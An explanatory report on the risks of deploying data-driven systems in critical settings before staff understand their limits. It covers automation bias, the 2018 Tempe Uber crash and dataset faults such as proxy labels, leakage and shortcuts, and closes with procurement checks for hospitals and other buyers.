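# Deploying data-driven systems in critical functions before staff understand their limitations: dataset problems and human-machine handoffs

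## What goes wrong when a system arrives before its operators are ready

A data-driven system is software that developers train or tune on recorded examples instead of writing each rule by hand. The term covers both a hospital risk score with a dozen inputs and a large language model. Many organisations now use such systems in critical functions, where a wrong or late decision can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or loss of an essential service. They usually also keep an operator, a person who uses, checks or supervises the system's output and is responsible for acting when it is wrong.

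In hospitals, predictive models use patients' records to score, for example, their risk of sudden decline, and a nurse or doctor decides how to respond to a high score. According to ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict how inpatients' health would change or what risks they faced.

Police face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with stored photographs and returns a likely match, which a detective then has to check. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested and jailed a man for check fraud after a match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint alleges that the detective relied on the match alone, although department policy treated a match only as a lead. A federal judge let the suit go ahead in November 2026, according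 to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, a count that may include this one.

Some cars steer and brake by themselves while an operator sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. One such car was involved in a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, which investigators reconstructed almost second by second.

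These problems can also occur with less powerful models. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a review of incidents by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that harm so far correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities and that many of the cases involve single-purpose systems.

### What makes a deployment premature

A deployment is premature if the organisation does not know what errors the system makes in that particular setting, if operators cannot recognise its main failure modes, or if there is no tested way of working when it fails. A failure mode is a specific way in which the system, or the work around it, goes wrong. For example, "it scores patients too low when their blood results arrive late" describes a failure mode, while "it is sometimes inaccurate" is too vague.

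A vendor's accuracy figure describes the cases the vendor tested, so staff cannot use it to learn the pattern of errors at their own site. Patients, cameras and record-keeping differ from site to site. A difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use is called dataset shift. Errors may also come from a proxy label, which is a recorded quantity that developers train on in place of the thing they want to predict, such as arrests in place of crimes. An organisation can look for local errors with a silent trial, in which it runs the system on live cases at the place of use and hides the output from the people making the decisions.

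Many hospitals have skipped local checks of any kind. In the 2023 survey data behind Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. Healthcare Dive gives higher figures for 2024, with 82% testing for accuracy, 74% testing for bias and 79% doing some evaluation or monitoring after launch. But ASTP adds that fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models, so a hospital counted in the 82% can still be using an untested model on a ward.

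Two habits make it harder for operators to recognise a failure. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it usually works. Automation bias is giving a system's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two resulting errors: omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission, in which a person acts on the system's wrong advice. The Kentucky arrest would be a commission error if the complaint is accurate. The paper's starkest example does not involve AI. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters on evidence from a faulty accounting system, and the people in charge found mass theft easier to believe than a software fault. To check whether staff would do better, a manager can place test cases with known answers, called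 seeded cases, in ordinary work and see whether anyone catches the system's error.

A fallback is how staff work when the system fails, and it has to cover a system that is wrong as well as one that is unavailable or switched off. Two other arrangements feed into it. A referral is a rule that sends a case to a person before the system's output takes effect. A handoff passes a decision or control between the system and a person, or between people acting on the output, during live operation. All of these can exist only on paper. Florence had a rule that a match was only a lead, but allegedly nothing in the detective's work enforced it.

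Kahn and colleagues refer to hundreds of incidents in which a system went into use without adequate training for its users, a clear account of its limits, or policies for its use. These incidents establish a pattern, but they don't establish how often organisations deploy prematurely, because nobody has counted the similarly unprepared deployments that ended without harm.

### Why data faults and operator faults compound

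Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system errs, and *m* the chance that the operator misses an error when there is one. The share of cases that go wrong unnoticed is then

*uncaught errors = e × m*

A more accurate tool can leave a hospital with more uncaught errors if staff check its output less. In an invented example, a triage tool errs in 4% of cases and nurses miss a quarter of its errors, so 1% of cases go wrong. The vendor then halves the error rate to 2%. If the nurses still missed a quarter of the errors, 0.5% of cases would go wrong. But if they check less because errors are now rare, and miss 60% of them, 1.2% of cases go wrong.

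So *m* depends on the system as well as the staff. It varies with how often the system fails, whether a failure looks any different from a success, and how much time remains once the failure shows. Researchers have tried to measure these effects in experiments on complacency and automation bias, but the multiplication alone explains why a safety case that treats *e* and *m* as separate quantities can be badly wrong. A data fault can raise both. If the training records held few patients of some kind, the system makes more errors on those patients, and it still prints their scores in the usual format with nothing to mark them as doubtful. If a wrong entry in the chart caused the error, a nurse who checks the score against the same chart will find that the two agree.

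It is also easy to measure the wrong thing. An operator who accepts every output of a system that is right 98% of the time will be right 98% of the time. That looks excellent, but the operator misses every system error, so *m* is 100%. Measuring *m* requires cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The formula also omits the harm done when an operator wrongly overrules a correct output, and Kahn and colleagues include a military case of this. If an organisation lowers *m* by teaching staff to distrust everything, they will wrongly overrule correct outputs more often.

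### When nearly every alarm is false

The rarity of a system's target shapes much of what operators come to expect from the system. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the target is present. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Operators see flags, not sensitivity or specificity, and the measure that matters to them is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true.

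Suppose 100 cases in 100,000 are true, and a system has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

The system finds 99 of the 100 true cases. But 5% of 99,900 is 4,995, so 99 of 5,094 flags are right, or about 2%. In general, with base rate *p*,

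*positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]*

In a clinic where one patient in ten has the condition, the same system would produce 9,900 true flags and 4,500 false ones, so about 69% of its flags would be right. This is one reason a system can earn a good reputation at a specialist centre but exhaust staff at a general one with false flags. At the lower base rate, specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.9% for even half the flags to be right.

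An operator who spends five minutes on each of those 5,094 flags needs about 425 hours to review them all, or more than four hours for every true case. Dismissing every flag unread would be correct 98% of the time but would miss all 99 true cases the system found. An operator who wrongly acted on just one in 50 of the false flags would act against about 100 people, as many as there are true cases. The one case the system missed is among the 94,906 unflagged people, whom nobody has a reason to check.

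Because false alarms wear people out and can cause harm themselves, designers often make a system slower to act. Uber's engineers did this with the brakes of a test car.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with a driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing, which used radar, cameras and lidar (laser ranging). It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was going about 45 mph on a dry road with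 street lights.

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class and from the object's earlier positions. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it could predict that they would cross only if it had steadily tracked them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded before the change.

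Radar picked Herzberg up 5.6 seconds before impact, and no sensor failed. What followed, as the NTSB reconstructed it from Uber's data, was this:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path, or event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switches between the two paths above |
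| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the crucial evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber had good reason to expect them on this route. The company's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's training course even sent motorised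 dummies into the road so that operators could practise for this situation.

In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, the software behaved as designed. Engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so when the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second to verify the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If a crash was still avoidable afterwards, it braked up to a set limit. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have intervened, but Uber had set them to switch off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's movement. Its standard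 system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors and came from the car's manufacturer.

That left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In-car video showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was watching her phone. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed this, saying that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging application on another phone.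 In both accounts she was looking away from the road. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's procedure put two operators in each car, one at the wheel and another beside them to log the system's behaviour. The company merged the jobs after it installed a tablet that made logging simpler, and the change let it run more cars. The driver lost a second observer and, as the NTSB noted, a constant reminder of what the job was. Cameras could have partly made up for this, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. These reviews did find violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone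 had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Drawing on earlier research, the Board argued that the better the automation, the more likely its operator is to miss a failure. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote, "Automation performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem." Vasquez, the operator, had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

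Complacency may not fully explain this. Vasquez set the phone in place in the garage, before the car had done anything that could affect her trust in it, which looks more like ordinary rule-breaking. For anyone running such a programme, the distinction matters less than it seems, because eighteen other operators had done something similar and the design relied on one unobserved person staying alert through hours in which almost nothing happened. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, calls this "the illusion of human judgment" in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, where the cases include two friendly aircraft that Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003.

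Investigators of the Uber crash explicitly ruled out the operator's training and her knowledge of the system as factors. She had completed a course of at least three weeks that covered the system's limitations, so the crash is not evidence that untrained operators are dangerous. Uber's design did not account for a known local hazard, and nobody had shown that its fallback worked with only one person in the car. Operators must be able to recognise a failure mode during an ordinary shift, and a written test at the end of a course cannot establish that they can.

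Uber halted road testing the next day, and a week later Arizona suspended its permission to test. Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The cars again carried two people, a camera raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The new software kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and no longer suppressed braking. Two years later Uber gave up the programme. Aurora (2020), a self-driving company, announced that it was acquiring the unit and that Uber would invest $400 million in Aurora; Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put Uber's resulting stake at 26%. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, NHPR reported.

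### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had criticized the kind of arrangement used in that car 35 years earlier. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. It begins with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

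Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. People also retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they build it up by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than normal running, but the person taking over has had less practice.

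Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators will not monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Uber's rule that operators hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake has the same weakness. Bainbridge's sharpest point is that if the organisation installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

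Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is usually cited for its conclusion that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also thought that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which their successors would not have. A hospital that introduces a diagnostic model today has senior doctors who learned without one, but those doctors will eventually leave.

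Bainbridge's paper is an argument that relies on existing evidence and reports no new measurements, and not all of it applies to these systems. Skill decay explains little about the Tempe crash, where Vasquez only needed to brake. Nor does the half-hour limit on sustained attention, since Vasquez had been looking away since early in the trip. A clerk who checks benefit decisions has no process to stabilise and may be able to spend ten minutes on a doubtful case. Bainbridge allowed for such differences by sorting failures according to how fast they develop. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost to build. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised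 against building the process. Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, withheld braking for one second, and then sounded an alert for the driver.

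## Checking the data the system was built on

A data-driven system learns from past records, so a buyer who wants to know where it will fail must first ask what those records contain. Six checks cover the main known faults, and none requires access to the system's code.

| Check | Question for the supplier | Answer that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Label | What recorded quantity does the model predict, and how does it differ from what we want to know? | It stands in for the real aim, and nobody has compared the two for each group of people |
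| Coverage | How many true cases came from each group, site and situation we will deal with? | None, or too few to measure performance, for a group or situation we expect |
| Age | How many records come from each year, and what has changed since? | Nobody has tested the model on records made since the last major change |
| Timing | Did every input exist at the moment of decision? | The supplier used finished records and cannot reconstruct what staff knew at the time |
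| Shortcuts | Did true cases and non-cases come from the same places and equipment? | They came from different sources, and nobody has tested the model within a single source |
| Overlap | How did you keep the same people out of both the training and the test data? | The supplier split the data by image or visit, or merged public datasets without tracing their origins |

If an answer falls in the last column, the project should stop until the supplier repairs the fault or shows that it does no harm where the system will be used. The project should also stop if the answer is "We don't know."

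### What the label measures

Developers train a model to predict a label, a quantity that somebody recorded for each past case. A proxy label stands in for the quantity they want to predict. The best-known example comes from US care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

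Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined a widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had the tool's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later health, for 6,079 people who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015.

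The model predicted cost accurately. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients, and their blood pressure and blood test results were worse. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this to barriers such as transport and working hours, and to patients' dealings with doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

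The usual accuracy test compares predictions with the label, so it cannot detect this fault, however many patients it includes. The supplier has to compare each group's scores separately with a measure closer to the real aim, such as blood pressure or blood sugar.

The study's most quoted result is that the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation with the original scores. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick. They also trained new models on different labels, and here the change was smaller, though still large:

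| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The researchers judged that all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. The choice between them nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but a buyer who compared only overall performance would have had little reason to worry about it.

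Doctors made the final decision on enrolment but corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. A random draw of patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures is well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version.

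A count of diagnoses is still a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Workplace accident reports have a similar problem. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding staff for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any. A model trained on reports from an employer that does this could rate the sites where staff don't report accidents as the safest.

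### Who and what is missing

An organisation's records leave out whatever it never saw or never wrote down. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners who build AI for health, farming, conservation and other high-stakes work. One team trained a model to predict where poachers would strike. After patrollers disputed its predictions, the team learned that its data lacked most of the attacks. Patrols that followed the model might have crowded into some areas and left others open to poachers.

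Moving a system to a new place can create the same kind of gap. In March 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said at the National Academies workshop that Cruise had expanded to the city without training its system enough on such buses. Her IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, adds that the software had estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected lidar data that located it correctly.

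Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives a different account of the crash. It says that the software first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus pulled out. The software predicted that the hidden front would keep moving forward and the rear would follow, so the car braked too late. A software release in January 2023 had introduced the fault. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* says that its cars encountered bendable buses every day, and that this car had correctly identified the bus as one.

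Cruise had an interest in presenting the crash as a rare software error, but if its account is right, the crash is a poor example of a system that had never learned about a local type of vehicle. Cummings's general advice, that a system developed for one place needs new data before it moves to another, doesn't depend on this case. Asking about types of object has limits for a buyer. If a city had asked whether Cruise's data included articulated buses, the company could have truthfully said yes. The city would have had to ask about situations, such as a bus that pulls out, hides its own front section and then stops. Cruise had found no other collision from this cause in more than a million driverless miles, so a shorter test would probably have missed the problem.

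A group can also be present in the data but too small for a useful test. Suppose a supplier reports 90% sensitivity for patients over 85, because the system found 27 of 30 true cases. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples:

*interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is 0.9, *n* is 30, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.855 ± 0.111, or about 74% to 97%. The system may miss anywhere from one in 30 to one in four of the true cases among these patients. If the hospital had decided beforehand to require at least 85% sensitivity, this test would not show that the system met that standard. With 270 of 300 cases found, the sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would narrow to between 86% and 93%.

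Getting those cases takes a lot of data. If 2% of patients over 85 have the condition, the supplier needs about 1,500 of them to get 30 true cases, and 15,000 to get 300. Overall sensitivity is no substitute for a separate figure for this group, because a serious failure in a small group can move it by less than one percentage point. In a test with 1,000 true cases, 30 of them from the older group, a system that finds 902 of the other 970 but only 21 of the 30 has an overall sensitivity of 92.3%. If it found 28 of the 30, overall sensitivity would be 93%.

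### How old the records are

Records go out of date when treatments, equipment, laws or habits change. A health practitioner told Sambasivan and colleagues that a COVID-19 model built on day 100 of the pandemic needed completely different assumptions from one built on day 1. Others said new regulations can make an input irrelevant.

Sometimes the change is as simple as a new unit of measurement. Suppose a hospital replaces its blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive one, and the laboratory starts reporting nanograms per litre instead of nanograms per millilitre. A reading of 0.04 becomes 40. Software can convert the units, but the new test also picks up mild damage that the old one missed, so a given diagnosis now covers a different mix of patients.

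The buyer should ask how many records come from each year, because a dataset labelled "from 2012 to 2025" may come mostly from before 2018. The buyer should also ask when equipment, coding or treatment changed, and how the supplier tested the model. If the supplier shuffled all the years together and held back a random fifth for testing, the model had already trained on records from the same years as its test cases. It is fairer to train the model on the earlier years and test it on the latest. The data will keep changing after launch, so a model that passes this test still needs monitoring.

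### Inputs from after the decision

Developers usually train a system on finished records, which include facts that nobody knew at the point when the system would have to answer, a problem data scientists call leakage.

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 hospital patients, 200 fell. Staff referred 150 of those to a physiotherapist after the fall, and referred 300 other patients for unrelated reasons. The finished record shows who was referred, but not whether the referral came before or after a fall. A model that predicts falls by flagging everyone with a referral identifies 150 of the 200 patients who fell, a sensitivity of 75%, and a third of its flags are correct. On the ward, the model has to warn staff before a fall, when none of those 150 referrals exists. It therefore flags only the 300 other patients and predicts none of the falls.

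A real model would combine the referral with dozens of other inputs, so its performance would drop without collapsing, and the fault would be harder to see. Two warning signs are a surprisingly good test result and a single administrative field that contributes much of the model's performance. The proper check is to rebuild each record as it stood at the time of prediction. This requires knowing when staff could see each entry, which can differ from when the event happened. For example, a blood sample taken at six in the morning may not produce a result until nine.

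Some inputs pass this check but still add little information. For example, an order for a scan exists before the diagnosis, but a doctor placed it because she already suspected the disease. Predictions that rely on the order mostly reflect that suspicion. Labels can also have timing problems, such as when developers define sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals assign after treatment.

### Shortcuts

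A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to what the model is meant to detect. If all the COVID-19 scans in a dataset come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a model can score perfectly by recognising the first hospital's scanner. At a third hospital with a single scanner, such a model would give every patient the same answer.

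Early in the pandemic, many papers described models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed these models. Its search, which ran to October 2020, found 2,212 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 415, and reading the full texts left 319. Excluding papers that did not document their methods well enough for others to reproduce them left 61, none of which described a model fit for clinical use. The documentation rule also removed papers from well-regarded journals, so the review does not show that every excluded model was bad, but no hospital could have checked those models from what their developers had published.

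In 16 of the 61 papers, the comparison group came from a set of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, commonly without the papers saying so. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could do well by telling adults from children. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment that removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUC of between 0.92 and nearly 1. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing.) It could also identify COVID-19 cases without the lungs, with an AUC of 0.68. Another possible shortcut is the direction of the X-ray. Hospitals often use a different view for patients too sick to stand, and a model can associate the view itself with severe disease.

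Testing at a second hospital helps, but it can miss a shortcut that works there too. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, for example, a model that detects the bed will pass at both. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built like those in the early studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts and did poorly on new data. It warned that the original data and the outside test set can share shortcuts, and found that shortcuts could arise even when researchers collected the data more carefully.

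Suppliers can test more directly by blanking out the part of the image that matters and checking whether the model still performs as well. They can also compare true cases with non-cases from the same scanner, or run a COVID-19 model on scans from before 2020, when every positive is false. Software can also search a dataset for likely shortcuts. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes one such tool and quotes the medical AI researcher Unberath on why it is needed: "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction." A bias in the dataset only makes a shortcut possible, so the supplier still has to test whether the model relies on it.

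### Overlap between training and test data

A test measures performance on new cases only if those cases were not used to train the model. The simplest way to break this rule is to split a dataset by image when each patient has several. Suppose every patient has five images and the developer randomly puts 80% of all images into the training set. For any test image, the chance that none of the patient's other four images are in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So more than 99% of the test images show a patient who also appears in the training data, and the model can do well by recognising that patient's ribcage. Developers should put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

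Overlap is harder to notice when datasets have been copied and merged. Roberts and colleagues describe "Frankenstein datasets", which are assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. The makers of one had combined several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. A team that trains on one dataset and tests on another that overlaps with it may mistakenly believe the test is independent. One of the 61 papers reported outside validation on a dataset that included its training data. Only 12 of the 61 used a separate source for testing.

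Even a clean public test set becomes less reliable when many teams compete on it. The leading models rank highly partly because their design choices happened to suit those particular cases.

Public health datasets still have these problems. *Study raises concerns about AI health-prediction models trained on unreliable datasets*, a Queensland University of Technology news item on 2026 research, reports that some models for predicting stroke and diabetes risk may have been trained on datasets whose origins nobody can verify. A supplier that doesn't know where its records came from cannot answer any of the six questions. Yesil Science's *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (2026) reports that public collections of medical images frequently lack basic technical features needed to train a model. Roberts and colleagues had already found a version of this problem in 2020,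 when many public COVID-19 images were compressed copies without the scanner details needed to test for a shortcut.

### Why these faults surface late

Of the 53 practitioners Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a data fault that causes growing problems later in a project. 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. The most common type, reported by 55%, arose when a system trained on tidy data was used in the physical world. Models for detecting eye disease failed on images with small specks of dust. One health practitioner said that a drop of oil or water on an image could make a model misclassify the blur as cancer. Cascades of this type took up to two or three years to appear, nearly always after the system was in use.

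Teams found data problems late because they mostly judged their data by the accuracy of the whole system. If the test data come from the same clean source as the training data, both have the same fault, so testing may not reveal it. Incentives made the delay worse. Practitioners said that work on models led to publications and jobs, while work on data went unrewarded. Their courses had used clean practice datasets, yet 74% of them had to collect data from scratch. Teams often brought in subject experts only to gather data or fix problems. The patrollers, for example, could have said at the start which attacks were missing from the data.

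The interviews date from 2020, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks and relied on self-reports, so the 92% does not estimate how many AI projects have data faults. The study is better evidence of how such faults go undetected. Based on it, a buyer might ask who on the supplier's side knew the work that the records describe, and when that person first looked at them.

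### What documentation can tell a buyer

A supplier with good records can answer most of the six questions in writing. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard form for this in 2018, the datasheet, which describes a dataset's purpose, contents and suitable uses, and how it was collected, cleaned and labelled. At about the same time, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which describes the finished model's intended use and reports its performance separately for different groups and conditions. A buyer needs both, because even a good datasheet does not show how well the model works, and a model card may contain very little about the data.

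Health care has more specific standards. In late 2024, STANDING Together, an international group, recommended that the makers of health datasets say who is in the data, who is missing and why, and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity. It also recommended that developers check how their systems perform for groups at risk of harm. TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, lists what a study of a prediction model should report. It updates one of the checklists that Roberts and colleagues recommended after finding that most papers disclosed little. Of the 215 deep-learning papers they excluded, 61% did not properly explain how the developers had chosen the final model. Of the 37 papers that passed, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test groups.

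About a fifth of the practitioners studied by Sambasivan and colleagues had run into trouble because of poor documentation between organisations. Some had to discard part or all of a dataset, and they usually discovered the problem by chance while looking through individual records.

But a dataset can have a serious fault even when its documentation is complete and honest. A datasheet for the care-management tool would have correctly given its label as total medical cost, but only a reader who knew how US health spending differs by race would have seen the danger. The poaching team could not have listed attacks it had never heard of. Documentation also describes only the supplier's data, so somebody has to compare it with the buyer's. A hospital can do this with a one-page table that lists its patients' ages and diagnoses, its equipment and its record-keeping habits next to the supplier's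 figures. Where it can, it should also ask to see a few dozen raw records with their labels, since people who do the work often spot implausible entries quickly.

### When the training data are secret

An organisation that buys a large language model often cannot get answers to these questions, because many developers do not disclose their training data. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A hospital can learn the broad kinds of source from a summary, but not whether the training data included enough discharge letters in Polish, or whether it included the test questions.

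The buyer then has to replace most of the questions about data with tests of behaviour. Label faults are still possible, because developers commonly tune these models on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating is a proxy for correctness. People can give a confident, well-written mistake a good rating, so specialists should mark a sample of answers against the source documents, ignoring style. To check coverage, the buyer has to write test cases for each language, group and type of request it expects. Small samples leave uncertainty here too. If the model makes no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

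Staff can check for outdated knowledge by asking the system about rules that changed recently. New York City gave businesses a chatbot to explain the laws they had to follow. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society told the National Academies workshop that the chatbot gave out wrong information that put workers' and tenants' rights at risk. City lawyers could have tested for this by asking it questions whose answers they knew, without knowing anything about the training data.

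With a language model, the buyer usually controls what goes into the prompt, so it is easier than with a conventional model to confirm that each item would exist at the moment of use. To test whether the model relies on irrelevant details, staff can change one that should not matter, such as a patient's name or the order of the facts, and compare the answers. Cummings notes in IEEE Spectrum that reordering the words of a prompt can change the reply.

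A public exam or benchmark may well be in the training data, so the buyer should assume it is and treat a high score as weak evidence of how the system will perform on new cases. The buyer needs test cases that have never been online, preferably ones written after the model's release, and should keep the answers out of anything it sends to the supplier.

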